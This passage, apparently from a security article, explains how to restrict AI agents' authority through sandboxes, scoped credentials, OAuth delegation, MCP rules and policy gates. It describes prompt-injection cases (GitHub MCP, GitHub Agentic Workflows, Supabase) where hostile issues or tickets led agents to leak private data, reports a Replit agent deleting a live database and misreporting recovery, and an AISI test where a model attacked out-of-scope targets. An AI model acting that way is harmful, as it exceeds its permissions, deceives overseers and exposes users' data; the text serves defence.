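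| What it confines | Agent and control | What enforces it | Relies on the model's compliance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directories | Claude Code: directory limits in its sandbox | Operating system | No |
| Files | Cursor: protection for hidden configuration files | The application | No |
| Repositories | Devin: repositories that the user selects | Virtual machine or container | No |
| Network hosts | Claude Code: list of permitted hosts | Operating system | No |
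| Network hosts | Codex: network off by default | Operating system | No |
| Network hosts | OpenClaw: network settings of its container | Container | No |
| Whatever the text describes | Claude Code's CLAUDE.md file, Cursor's rules files, Devin's planning instructions | The model | Yes |

Claude Code, for example, offers both kinds of control. A developer can write "work only in /project" in CLAUDE.md, but this is an instruction that a hostile file can contradict. If she sets the same directory in the sandbox, the operating system blocks access to anything outside it. Wang and colleagues found that ordinary users mostly write their rules in natural language, while the firmer controls require a configuration file or administrator rights. The people least able to judge the difference therefore tend to get the weaker limit.

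The controls outside the model also differ in strength. Claude Code's blocklist matches commands such as curl and wget, which fetch data from the internet, but an agent could write a short script that makes the same connection without them. A list of permitted hosts, enforced by the operating system, is stronger because it applies to every program in the sandbox.

These boundaries tend to widen with use. Many systems let a user click "always allow" on an agent's request, and the permission then lasts for the session or permanently. Wang and colleagues name only Cursor's administrator policy and OpenClaw as allowing scope to be narrowed. Some boundaries, such as the sandbox mode in Codex, are fixed at the start and so can't widen this way. Their comparison rests on public documentation, and one researcher coded most of it, so individual entries may be wrong or out of date.

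### One credential for public and private repositories

In May 2025 the security firm Invariant Labs showed the risk of giving one credential access to too many resources. Its *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack through GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. The server gave the agent the user's private information because the server worked on the user's own account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains.

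The demonstration used several private repositories and a public one containing a Pac-Man game. Anyone can file an issue, such as a bug report, in a public repository, and the researchers filed one with hidden instructions. When the user asked the agent to look at the open issues, it read the researchers' issue, fetched data from the private repositories and published it in a pull request (a proposed change) on the public repository. The data included the user's salary and plans to move to South America. The model was Claude 4 Opus, then very new, and its safety training did not prevent the leak.

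A credential limited to the Pac-Man repository would have stopped the agent from reading the private data. A read-only credential would have blocked the pull request, but the private data would still have entered the model's input and could have leaked through another tool. Invariant Labs recommends giving the agent access only to the repositories it needs. It also offers a rule that, once an agent has used one repository in a session, blocks calls to any other.

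This rule works even if the credential is too broad, and the user does not have to choose the repository in advance. But it blocks some legitimate work, such as updating two repositories that depend on each other. A tool that searches every repository at once would need separate treatment, because its calls don't specify a single repository to compare. Invariant Labs argues that ordinary token permissions are too rigid for agents, though it sells the software that enforces its rule.

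GitHub Agentic Workflows, a feature that lets a team describe a task in plain language and have an agent carry it out in response to events in a repository, showed the same weakness in 2026. InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) reports that the security firm Noma tested a workflow that read newly assigned issues, replied in comments, and could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones. According to SecurityWeek's *Critical Vulnerability Exposes GitHub Agentic Workflows to Prompt Injection*, the researchers filed a public issue that looked like a request from sales leadership, and the agent posted the contents of README files from public and private repositories in a public comment. GitHub's guardrails failed once the researchers added the word "additionally" to the request.

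The agent had strong barriers around it. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes a dedicated container, a firewall and a separate gateway for tool connections. Four months before Noma's disclosure, it also warned that a prompt-injected agent could put secrets into public issues, pull requests and comments. The barriers did not stop the leak because it went out through a comment, which the workflow was supposed to post. Limiting the agent to read access in the private repositories did not help either, because the attack only needed to read them.

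Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) calls the workflow misconfigured, which seems fair because an agent that answers public issues rarely needs private code. GitHub Next's *Control what your agentic workflows see with integrity filtering* describes a "repos" field that limits which repositories the agent can access. If that field had listed only the public repository, and software outside the model had enforced it, the agent could not have fetched the private file.

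A private repository is a security boundary against any credential that doesn't grant access to it, but the workflow's credential did grant access. Vijendra Malhotra, a commentator quoted by InfoQ, goes too far in concluding that a private repository "was never a security boundary" because it held only while every reader was a human employee.

### A database credential exempt from row-level rules

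Separate repositories at least give an administrator an obvious boundary for restricting access. In a demonstration reported in July 2025, the hostile text and the secret were in the same database. Researchers at General Analysis built the demonstration on Supabase, a database service for application developers. Supabase supports row-level security, which uses table rules to set which rows each role may read or change.

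In the demonstration, as the security vendor Pomerium describes it, a customer could only create a ticket and add messages to it. Human support staff could read and answer tickets but had no access to sensitive tables. The developer's coding agent, Cursor, connected with a credential called service_role, which ignores all row-level rules, so it had far more access than the customers whose tickets it was reading.

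Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes researchers who describe an attack made through a customer's ticket. The ticket tells the agent to read a table of integration tokens, which are credentials for other services, and add its contents to the ticket. When the developer asks for the latest tickets, the agent may follow that instruction, and the customer can then read the tokens in the reply. Willison calls the combination of private data, exposure to hostile instructions and a way to send data out a "lethal trifecta".

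Supabase offered a read-only mode, which would have stopped the agent from writing the tokens into the ticket. But Willison still saw enormous risk in a read-only connection, since the agent could read the whole database and might have another tool that sends data out. Supabase could also limit the agent to one project, but this would not have prevented the leak, because the tickets and the tokens were in the same project. Access had to be limited by table or row. A credential with the human support role's permissions would have done this, because that role could not read the tokens.

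Supabase's reply, *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025), denies that the connection "bypassed" row-level security. It says the rules remain fully enforced but concedes that the connection may run with higher privilege, as it did here. The disagreement is mostly about wording, since the database applied its rules correctly and those rules exempted the credential the agent was using.

Supabase also says it knew of no customer who had lost data this way. It had tried wrapping query results in warnings to the model and using other models to spot dangerous content, but found that these measures only reduced the risk. Its main advice is to connect agents only to development databases or to data with the personal details removed. A development database would have kept real tokens out of reach even with the overly broad credential, unless someone had copied them into it. Supabase admits that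 many people who build software with AI have no development database and work on live data.

### Development work on a live database

*An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, the same month, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted live data without any attacker prompting it. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The user, Jason Lemkin of SaaStr, had spent nine days building an application with the agent. By SaaStr's account, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles, and the agent ran destructive commands after its queries came back empty. The agent then wrongly reported that the data could not be recovered.

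The freeze was only an instruction to the agent. According to SaaStr's account, the biggest problem was that the agent had direct access to the production database, which held live data. Nothing separated that database from development work. If the agent's credential had worked only on a development database, the damage would have been confined to test data. Read-only access to production would also have prevented the deletion, but the agent could still have read the executives' records.

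The Stack quotes Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, as saying that the company had begun rolling out automatic separation of development and production databases "to prevent this categorically". He also said that Replit had backups. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes a default development database where users can test changes to the database's structure without touching live data. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence*, the feature was then in beta and would reach all users automatically. This matters because users who don't know that development work can reach live data won't think to separate the two.

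Wang and colleagues present the deletion as an example of an agent's scope growing gradually. SaaStr's account fits a simpler explanation, that the agent had too much access because the platform did not separate the two databases. Reviewing accumulated "always allow" clicks would catch gradual growth, but it would miss access that came with the platform.

Separation prevents this kind of deletion only while the agent's credential is limited to the development database. A finished change still has to reach production, and the risk returns if the agent can apply it there with full write access. It is safer for a person or a fixed release program to hold the production credential and apply the change after review. The agent can then prepare a command that would delete the live records, but cannot run it.

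## How authority is passed from user to application to agent

Restricting an agent's credential to one project doesn't show whose authority the agent is using. If the agent uses an employee's own credentials or a shared account, the ticket database can identify either the employee or the agent, but not both. The agent needs a credential that identifies both and limits what it may do for her. Delegation is the passing of some of one principal's authority to another in this way.

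Companies commonly delegate authority with OAuth, a family of standards that lets a program act for a person at another service without knowing that person's password.

### Scopes and audiences

In OAuth, a program that wants access to data, called the client, gets an access token from an authorization server, which is often part of a company's sign-in system. The client sends the token with each request to the service that holds the data. The token is often a signed record of what the client may do, so the service can check the signature and read those limits without contacting the authorization server.

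A token's scope is a list of permissions, such as tickets:read. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin et al., RFC 8693) leaves the meaning of each permission to the service. If the ticket server's developers defined tickets:read to cover every ticket, anyone holding a token with that permission can read every ticket.

A token's audience is the service that should accept it. A payroll server should refuse a token whose audience is the ticket server, even if the signature is valid.

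If a token has several audiences (servers meant to accept it), every scope in the token applies at all of them. Suppose an agent needs to write tickets and read salaries, and requests one token with the scopes "read" and "write" for both the ticket server and the salary server. That token also lets it write salaries. Requesting a separate token for each server, with only the scopes needed there, avoids this.

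### One request in four hops

Suppose an employee reports a broken laptop. The agent has to read her ticket, check whether the laptop is under warranty, and reply. It starts a second agent, called a sub-agent, to search the device records.

| Hop | Credential | What it proves |
|---|---|---|
| Employee signs in to the help desk | ID token from the company's sign-in system | This employee has signed in to this application |
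| Help desk calls the agent | Access token with the agent as its audience | The help desk may call the agent for this employee |
| Agent calls the ticket server | New access token with the ticket server as its audience | The agent may read and answer tickets for her |
| Agent starts a sub-agent, which calls the device server | New access token with the device server as its audience | The sub-agent may read device records for her |

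The ID token identifies the employee but gives no access to tickets. At the second hop, the agent's harness checks the help desk's access token. The harness should keep this token out of the model's input, because hostile text could get the model to repeat it in a reply. The harness also can't use the token at the ticket server, because the token was issued for a different audience, so it has to exchange the token for one meant for that server.

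### Token exchange and the record of actors

In a token exchange, the harness sends the authorization server the token it received from the help desk, a second token that proves its own identity, and the name of the ticket server. The authorization server checks both tokens against its policy and issues a new one. The employee's token can also identify a party that may act for her, and the authorization server can check whether the agent is that party. Jones and colleagues warn that if the authorization server does not authenticate the client, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

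With impersonation, the new token identifies only the employee, and the ticket server treats the agent as if it were her. A delegation token also identifies the agent. To get one, the harness must include its own identity token in the request, but the authorization server still decides whether to record the agent.

The token for the third hop might contain these fields:

| Field | Value | Meaning |
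|---|---|---|
| iss | company-login | The authorization server that signed the token |
| sub | employee-2210 | The employee for whom the agent is acting |
| aud | ticket-server | The service that should accept the token |
| scope | tickets:read tickets:reply | What the agent may do there |
| exp | five minutes after issue | When the token stops working |
| client_id | support-agent | The program that requested the token |
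| act: sub | support-agent | The current actor |
| act: act: sub | help-desk | An earlier actor |
| cnf: jkt | fingerprint of a public key | The key that the agent must use with the token |

The nested "act" fields record the chain, but under the standard, the ticket server bases its decision only on the top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors are included for information only.

This matters for the payroll clerk's ticket about a broken spreadsheet, where the help desk's lack of access is the only reason to withhold salaries. The token lists the help desk only as an earlier actor, so the payroll server can't refuse the request because the help desk lacks access. The authorization server therefore has to intersect the permissions of the user, agent and application during the exchange, and issue no token that covers salaries.

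The record may also differ from one system to another. *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation* (McGuinness, 2026) says that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) says that the token exchange standard also lacks common rules for preserving and validating the chain of actors over several exchanges. Both documents propose remedies but are drafts. Until services agree on a format, a company that works with outside vendors should not assume that the chain will arrive intact.

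### Binding a token to a key

Anyone who holds an ordinary OAuth token can use it, so engineers call it a bearer token. An attacker who finds one in a log file can use it until it expires. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* (Fett, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to tie the token to its sender.

The harness creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it requests a token, it proves it holds the private key, and the authorization server puts a fingerprint of the public key in the token. For every call, the harness signs a short proof that includes the request's address, the time and a unique identifier. The ticket server checks the signature against the fingerprint. Someone who has only the token cannot produce the proof, and the server can use the identifier to detect a copied proof.

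Key binding does not protect against prompt injection, because the harness will sign whatever call the model proposes. It also fails if the agent can read the private key, for example from a file on the machine where it runs commands. An attacker could then have the agent send out both the key and the token.

### The attenuation rule

A chain of tokens is safe to extend only if authority never grows along the way. If *P*ᵢ is the set of permissions at hop *i*, the attenuation rule is

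*P*ᵢ₊₁ ⊆ *P*ᵢ

In the laptop example, the help desk's token lets the agent read tickets, reply to them and read device records. The agent obtains one token for its own call, which covers only reading and replying to tickets, and another for the sub-agent, which covers only reading device records. If hidden text in a device record took over the sub-agent, it still couldn't send a reply, because its token doesn't cover tickets. Nothing in the chain can do more than the first token allowed, however long the chain gets.

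The rule should also cover time and the number of calls. If a token with five minutes left is used to obtain one that lasts an hour, the agent gets 55 minutes of access that nobody delegated.

Token exchange doesn't enforce any of this. Jones and colleagues say the new token might have a narrower scope, and they suggest scopes and short lifetimes as protection against abuse, but the authorization server's policy determines what it issues. The exchange also doesn't closely link the new token to the original. If an administrator revokes the employee's original token, the agent's token may keep working unless the company has built a way to pass the revocation on, though a short lifetime limits how long.

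### Forwarded tokens and tokens for the wrong service

Suppose the engineers skip the exchange. When the payroll clerk files her ticket, the help desk gives the agent one token with all her permissions and no audience, and each component forwards it unchanged. An outside vendor runs the device lookup tool, and an attacker has taken over the vendor's server. The attacker can present the clerk's token to the payroll server and read every salary, and the payroll log records the request as the clerk's.

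Audience restriction is meant to prevent this, but it works only if the authorization server records the token's intended audience and the receiving service checks it. If the payroll server checks only the signature and expiry date, it will accept a token whose recorded audience is the vendor's tool, because both services trust the same authorization server and the signature is valid. A scope of "read" may mean warranty dates at one service and salaries at the other.

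In *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*, Dissanayaka (2026) argues that a service should obtain its own credential for each service it calls, so that authority "never leaks sideways through the chain". This stops an attacker from replaying the clerk's token further along. But separate credentials alone don't prevent confused deputies, so the claim is too strong if it is meant to cover them. A tool could keep from forwarding the employee's narrow token and still call the payroll database with its own account, which can read everything. To prevent that, the tool's new credential has to carry the employee's limits.

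### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (28 July 2026 revision) applies OAuth to the servers through which agents reach tools. Its companion document, *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), adds rules on token forwarding and theft. Together they require some checks but leave much of the policy open.

| Matter | What the specification requires or recommends | What it leaves open |
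|---|---|---|
| Use of authorization | Optional | Whether a server checks callers at all |
| Audience | The client must identify the server when it requests a token, and the server must reject tokens meant for others | How the server verifies this if the authorization server records no audience |
| Calls to other services | The server must not forward the client's token | What the server's own credential can do there |
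| Scopes | The server should state the scopes a request needs, and the client should ask for no more | Which scopes exist and what each allows |
| Lifetime | Authorization servers should issue short-lived tokens | How short |

A server that runs as a local program and communicates through its standard input and output should take its credentials from its environment rather than follow the specification. If a developer puts a database password there, the protocol provides no audience restriction, scopes or record of actors.

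If an intermediary server uses one fixed identity at an outside service on behalf of many clients, the specification also requires it to get the user's consent for each client that registers automatically. Otherwise, an attacker could use stolen codes to obtain tokens the user never approved.

The July revision tightened several rules, including one that defends against a malicious authorization server tricking a client into handing over a code issued by an honest server. If a response includes the issuer's identity, the client must now compare it with the one it expected, but authorization servers still don't have to include it. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of the changes introduces a fundamentally new authorization concept, and that the main parts were already in earlier versions.

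When a token lacks a permission, the server should refuse the call and state which scopes the operation needs. A client acting for a user should then request a new token that combines its old scopes with the missing ones. Permissions can therefore build up over a long task instead of narrowing as it proceeds. A hostile ticket could also prompt the agent to attempt something that triggers such a request. The only obstacle would then be the user's consent or the authorization server's policy, and a user who has already approved several requests may well approve the next. Dissanayaka leaves it to software around the agent to check whether the extra permission matches what the user wanted.

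The core specification uses bearer tokens and does not require key binding. It also does not define a standard way to check the values in a tool call. A server can require different scopes depending on those values, but its developers must write that logic themselves. A company can therefore follow every mandatory rule and still let the agent open any employee's record with a scope called records:read.

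### Cross App Access

With ordinary OAuth, each user usually has to approve each connection between applications. If a hundred employees connect the help desk to an outside calendar service, their administrators may have no single place to see or remove those connections. Cross App Access, which the identity company Okta developed, moves the approval to their employer's identity provider, the system where employees sign in.

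For a connection from the help desk to the calendar service, it works as follows:

1. The employee signs in to the help desk through the identity provider.
2. The help desk asks the identity provider for permission to reach the calendar service on her behalf.
3. The identity provider checks the company's policy for that employee and those two applications. If the policy allows the connection, it issues a short-lived signed statement, known as an identity assertion grant or ID-JAG.
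4. The help desk presents the statement to the calendar service's authorization server and receives an ordinary access token.

The employee sees no consent screen, and an administrator can stop new connections for everyone by changing one policy. The Model Context Protocol adopted the same grant in an extension called Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which appeared on 18 June 2026, according to Raj's *MCP Server Authentication in 2026*. Protocol extensions are optional, so a company has to check that both its agent software and the tool's server support this one.

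The identity provider controls the connection, but individual calls don't pass through it. The calendar service still defines what its scopes allow, and an agent with a valid token can misuse that token. A user who no longer approves connections also loses a chance to notice one she didn't expect, so the company's policy has to be narrower than "any employee, any approved application".

### The AAuth draft

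OAuth assumes that clients know in advance which services they will use, but an agent may find a service during a task. *AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026) proposes a separate protocol in which every agent has its own signing key. The agent signs each request, so a stolen token is useless without the key. The user chooses a person server, which keeps track of the agents that act for her and handles her consent.

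In AAuth, a sub-agent has its own key but cannot request access. Its parent makes the request, and the person server checks it against what the user has allowed the parent to do. A sub-agent cannot start further sub-agents. If the user revokes the parent's access, the next request fails, though existing tokens may last up to an hour.

Hardt, however, rejects the subset rule for scopes when one service calls another. His example is a flight-booking service that must ask a payment processor to charge a card, which neither the user nor her agent could do directly. AAuth lets the second token include permissions the first lacked, but it cannot expire later than the first. The person server checks each call separately and can refuse any that doesn't fit the user's intent.

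The example is sound, but it doesn't require dropping the attenuation rule. The booking service has its own authority, just as the compiler in Hardy's story had a licence for its statistics file, and it can use that authority for payments while keeping it separate from the authority the user delegated. Hardt's alternative depends on how well the person server judges intent. Software can check with certainty whether one set of permissions contains another, but deciding whether a payment fits a written description of a task often requires interpretation.

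AAuth also gives the receiving service less information than a token with a record of actors does. In three of AAuth's five access modes, the service receives no identifier for the agent. A payroll server using one of those modes couldn't apply a separate limit to the agent, so the person server or the authorization service would have to apply one.

The draft is far from a standard. The version of 25 September 2026 is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards, and no IETF working group has adopted it. It expires in March 2027 unless Hardt renews it. That version removed the actor field and added a new type of token, so anyone building on AAuth now will probably have to rewrite some of their work.

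### AgentCap

OAuth tokens usually cover a kind of action for a period of time. Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, describe a system that issues a separate capability for each tool call the agent proposes. The agent declares a purpose with the call, and a policy engine outside the model checks seven conditions:

- The system has not suspended the agent.
- The policy lists the requested capability.
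- Protected values, such as a payment's recipient, come from a trusted source.
- The policy allows the declared purpose.
- The agent's trust score is high enough.
- The agent has completed any required earlier steps in the same session.
- The new capability would not form a forbidden combination with others the agent holds.

If all seven hold, the agent receives a signed token for that action and resource, with a time limit and a maximum number of calls. A gateway checks the token again before the call reaches the tool. In the banking example, permission to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. The model supplies the declared purpose, so the purpose check cannot establish whether it is the real one.

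Each token works only in the session the engine issued it for. If the company started a separate session for every application's request, a token from a payroll run would not work in a help-desk session, even though the same agent handles both.

An agent can delegate a token to a sub-agent in the same session. If *b* is the number of calls, *e* the expiry time and *d* the number of further delegations allowed, the new token must satisfy

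*b*′ ≤ *b*, *e*′ ≤ *e*, *d*′ < *d*

The action and resource must stay exactly the same. This prevents escalation, but it also means that an agent with a token for the whole ticket table cannot pass on a token for just one ticket.

Suresh and Gao tested AgentCap on 949 attacked cases from AgentDojo and 1,054 from InjecAgent, two public collections of tasks with planted hostile instructions. They used two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and the newer GPT-5.4. The table shows how often the attacker's action succeeded and how often the agent still completed the user's task.

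| Test and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

AgentCap greatly reduced the success of attacks, but it also lowered task completion when there was no attack, by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points depending on the tasks. Some attacks on GPT-4o still succeeded because they were aimed only at producing a harmful text reply, which a check on tool calls can't catch. Others used values that the policy did not protect, or arrived in fields that the policy had not labelled as untrusted.

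Each figure comes from a single run, so small differences, such as GPT-4o's slight improvement on AgentDojo, may be chance. The zeros also apply only to the attacks tested. Suresh and Gao wrote the AgentDojo policies from the descriptions of the test's tools and user tasks, though they finalized the policies before the runs and included no rules against particular attack texts. A company rarely has a complete list of what its employees will ask for, so its policies would probably block more legitimate work or leave more gaps.

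They also built five small scenarios to test individual parts:

1. **Limiting what the agent receives.** AgentCap issued only the four capabilities that the task needed, out of eight, and allowed every legitimate action.
2. **Containing an injection.** It blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended work. An agent with standing access made all three calls. A simpler system, with only time and call limits, allowed eight calls before the agent used up its budget.
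3. **Delegation.** AgentCap refused attempts to gain more authority through delegation.
4. **Forbidden combinations.** It blocked both attempts to hold two capabilities that the policy kept apart.
5. **Reuse by another agent.** It refused attempts to use delegated authority in an unrelated session. Together with the delegation scenario, this made nine refusals in nine attempts.

The scenarios are closer to software tests than to estimates of how often an attack would succeed. The gateway applies fixed rules, so repeating the same nine attempts would add little. The result supports the claim that the delegation and session checks work for the cases that Suresh and Gao thought of. It does not cover attackers who try other methods, and the design assumes that nobody can bypass the gateway or steal its signing keys. Attempts by an independent team to break the system, with policies written for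 a company's real work, would provide much stronger evidence.

The checks are fast, with a median time of 66.9 microseconds to issue a token and 151.4 microseconds to verify a three-level chain of delegation. Writing the policy is harder. When Suresh and Gao analysed their own customer-service policy, they found that two of its rules conflicted, so no agent could obtain the capability to delete a customer. That mistake blocked a legitimate action, but an overly permissive rule would have resulted in valid tokens for calls that nobody meant to allow.

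## How each action is checked outside the model

A token with the scope `tickets:reply` lets an agent reply to tickets, but the scope usually doesn't limit who receives the reply or what the agent attaches. The model chooses the recipient and attachments when it writes the call. A company can instruct the model to choose acceptable ones, or have software outside the model check them before the call runs.

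### When the limit is only an instruction

*Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks* (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026) describes a September 2026 test that gives some idea of how well models follow instructions. The researchers, working for the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, put three OpenAI models through simulated security exercises. Each exercise listed the networks that the model was allowed to attack. Earlier attempts had failed, and internet access appeared to be on by accident. The researchers tested whether a model would go beyond the listed networks with a supply-chain attack, which puts malicious code into software that other people rely on. Other language models made up the results of every tool call, so the tested models could not reach any real system. The researchers also switched off GPT-6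 Astra's cyber classifiers, the filters that OpenAI uses to block such activity.

GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver the malicious code, the last stage of an attack, in 29.2% of runs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives rates of 6.3% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5. Some runs ended before the model had finished, so longer runs might have produced higher rates.

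Souly and colleagues tested clearer wording on the ten scenarios that had produced the most violations in early testing. They added one sentence saying that anything not listed was out of scope, and last-stage attacks fell from 26 of 50 runs to 4 of 49. The attacks still occurred in about one run in twelve, even though the new instruction left little room for misunderstanding.

In the same ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82% of runs. In reply, it always received the same automated instruction to proceed using its best judgement. In 44% of runs it treated this as permission, sometimes after noting in its reasoning that the message was probably automated.

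These rates come from a model without its usual filters, in situations designed to elicit misbehavior, so they are poor estimates of the rates at a help desk. The model often suspected it was in a simulation, which may explain some of the attacks. But it also attacked targets it had earlier described as probably real, and sometimes attacked a target after concluding it was out of scope. A better understanding of the instruction would not have prevented those attacks.

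### The check, step by step

Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, divide an action into three phases. The model proposes it, software that is not a model decides on it, and a trusted adapter carries it out. The full check has six steps:

1. Intercept the call. The harness sends the proposed call to a gate instead of the tool. The gate holds the credential for the ticket server, so a call that goes around the gate fails.
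2. Fix the arguments. The gate turns the call into a complete request with exact values. It fills in defaults, replaces nicknames with full addresses and resolves shortcuts in file paths. It takes the identities of the agent, user and application from the session, never from text the model wrote.
3. Look up the policy. The gate passes the request to a policy engine, a program that compares requests with written rules.
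4. Refuse by default. The engine permits the request only if a rule allows it. If no rule applies, or the engine cannot load its rules, the gate refuses.
5. Execute the same request. The gate sends the tool exactly what the engine approved, without asking the model to write the call again.
6. Log the result. The gate records the request and the decision, including refusals, in storage that the agent cannot alter.

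Mistakes in steps 2 and 5 can defeat a correct policy. Suppose a rule lets the agent email report.pdf and the engine approves the request. If the agent then replaces the file before the gate sends it, the approved name refers to different contents. The gate can prevent this by taking its own copy of the file before the check and sending that copy.

Gee Rittenhouse of Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, say the most critical pattern for securing agents is to deny tool calls by default. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*, which reports their guidance, explains that this still works when the model misbehaves or hostile text has reached the prompt. Default denial also needs no record of normal behaviour, whereas the guidance recommends collecting at least 30 days of data before tuning rules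 that detect unusual behaviour.

### A policy for the help-desk agent

Cedar is a language for writing such rules. As *AutoCedar* (2026) explains, each rule permits or forbids a combination of principal, action and resource, and can add conditions. This policy lets the support agent read the ticket it is working on and reply to the person who filed it:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
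  action == Action::"read_ticket",
  resource
)
when {
  context.run.application == "help-desk" &&
  resource == context.run.ticket
};

permit (
  principal == Agent::"support-agent",
  action == Action::"reply_to_ticket",
  resource
)
when {
  context.run.application == "help-desk" &&
  resource == context.run.ticket &&
  context.call.recipient == resource.requester &&
  context.call.attachments == 0
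};
```

The harness recorded the values under context.run when the help desk started the agent. The values under context.call come from the model's proposed call. The ticket database supplies resource.requester, the address of the person who filed the ticket. The policy works because it checks a value the model chose against values it could not set. If the model also supplied the requester's address, an injected instruction could make that address match the value in the call.

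Suppose an employee has filed ticket 1203 about her laptop. The agent first proposes a normal reply. Later, hidden text in a device record leads it to propose a reply to an outside address.

| | Normal reply | Injected reply |
|---|---|---|
| Tool and ticket | reply_to_ticket, 1203 | reply_to_ticket, 1203 |
| Recipient | ana@company.example | audit@outside.example |
| Attachments | 0 | 0 |
| Is 1203 the ticket for this run? | Yes | Yes |
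| Did the recipient file it? | Yes | No |
| Decision | Permit | Refuse, because no rule permits it |
| What the gate does | Sends the reply and logs it | Sends nothing and logs the attempt |

A policy that listed only tool names would have allowed both calls. A call to read employee record 4471 fails for a simpler reason, which is that neither rule covers that action.

The policy doesn't check the text of the reply, so the agent can still tell the requester something it has learned that she shouldn't know. The GitHub workflow that leaked private files did so through a comment it had permission to post. Preventing such a leak requires rules that depend on what the agent has already read.

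### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

Rittenhouse and Johnson name two engines for applying default denial at scale, Cedar and Open Policy Agent (OPA). Cedar is specialised for authorization. A schema lists the kinds of principal, action and resource, and a validator checks each rule against it, so a misspelt field causes an error before the rule goes live. Cedar is built to deny a request unless an applicable rule permits it, as *RAISE* (2026) notes.

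OPA is a general-purpose engine that companies also use to decide things like which software may run on a server. Its rules, written in a language called Rego, can take almost any structured data and return almost any kind of answer. This makes OPA more flexible, but whoever writes the rules has to make refusal the default, and the gate has to treat a missing answer as a refusal.

*Brain API* (2026) describes how easily developers can get that default wrong. Its developers built a system to control several kinds of software through one set of rules and tested it on Cedar's published examples. They had modelled it on admission control, which allows a request unless a rule blocks it. Under that assumption, every Cedar policy would have allowed any request that its forbid rules didn't block, and its permit rules would have had no effect.

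They also found that rules comparing a field with a fixed value could express less than a quarter of Cedar's example policies, because authorization often depends on how two things are related. The help-desk policy must also compare two things, the recipient and the requester of that particular ticket, so a fixed list of approved addresses would not work.

Neither engine can take earlier calls into account unless the gate supplies that information. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) identifies this as a limitation of Cedar for agents, because the order of their actions often matters. A rule such as "no more than three replies per ticket" works only if the gate keeps the count and includes it in each request.

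How often attacks succeed with a policy engine in place depends on the rules and on whether every call reaches the engine, so the engine has no attack-success rate of its own.

### Progent: a policy that changes during the task

Writing a suitable policy by hand for each possible task would take too long. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the rules and uses fixed software to enforce them. Each rule allows or forbids calls to a tool when the call's arguments meet certain conditions. Progent checks the forbid rules first, then the allow rules, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

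In their example, a user asks an agent to do the weekly tasks listed in an email from Alice. The first policy allows only a search for that email. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent messages, posted to the user's account on Slack, a workplace chat service. The policy model therefore proposes adding tools to read mail and post to Slack. Once the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes limiting posts to that name.

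Progent treats these two changes differently. If *A*(*P*) is the set of calls that policy *P* allows, a new policy *P*′ takes effect automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical formulas can be satisfied, checks this condition for all possible arguments. A change that limits the Slack recipient passes, but one that adds tools fails and needs approval. If one of the messages contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an attacker, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows the agent to send email. If the message also leads the policy model to propose such a rule, the solver identifies the change as an expansion, and an approver can refuse it.

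Shi and colleagues used GPT-4o for both the agent and the policy model. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, another collection of agent tasks with planted instructions, the rate dropped from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining failures on ASB involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Task completion stayed about the same.

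In these main tests, however, Progent approved every expansion automatically, to simulate a careless user. The model could therefore widen its own limits, so the low attack success rates depended partly on the model not proposing the expansions the attacker wanted. When the policy was written from the user's request and then left unchanged, attacks succeeded 2.5% of the time. That result is better evidence of how well a limit works when later text cannot widen it.

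Even that figure depends on the user's task being trustworthy, as Shi and colleagues assume, but a help-desk task may be a ticket from a stranger. A company can add a fixed policy that takes priority over the generated one. Under Progent's algorithm, though, a call that the fixed policy neither allows nor forbids passes to the generated policy, which may allow it. The company would therefore have to list everything it wants to forbid, and might miss something. Shi and colleagues say the fixed policy confines the generated one, but this is true only of calls that the fixed policy explicitly forbids.

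### A ceiling set by the data's owner

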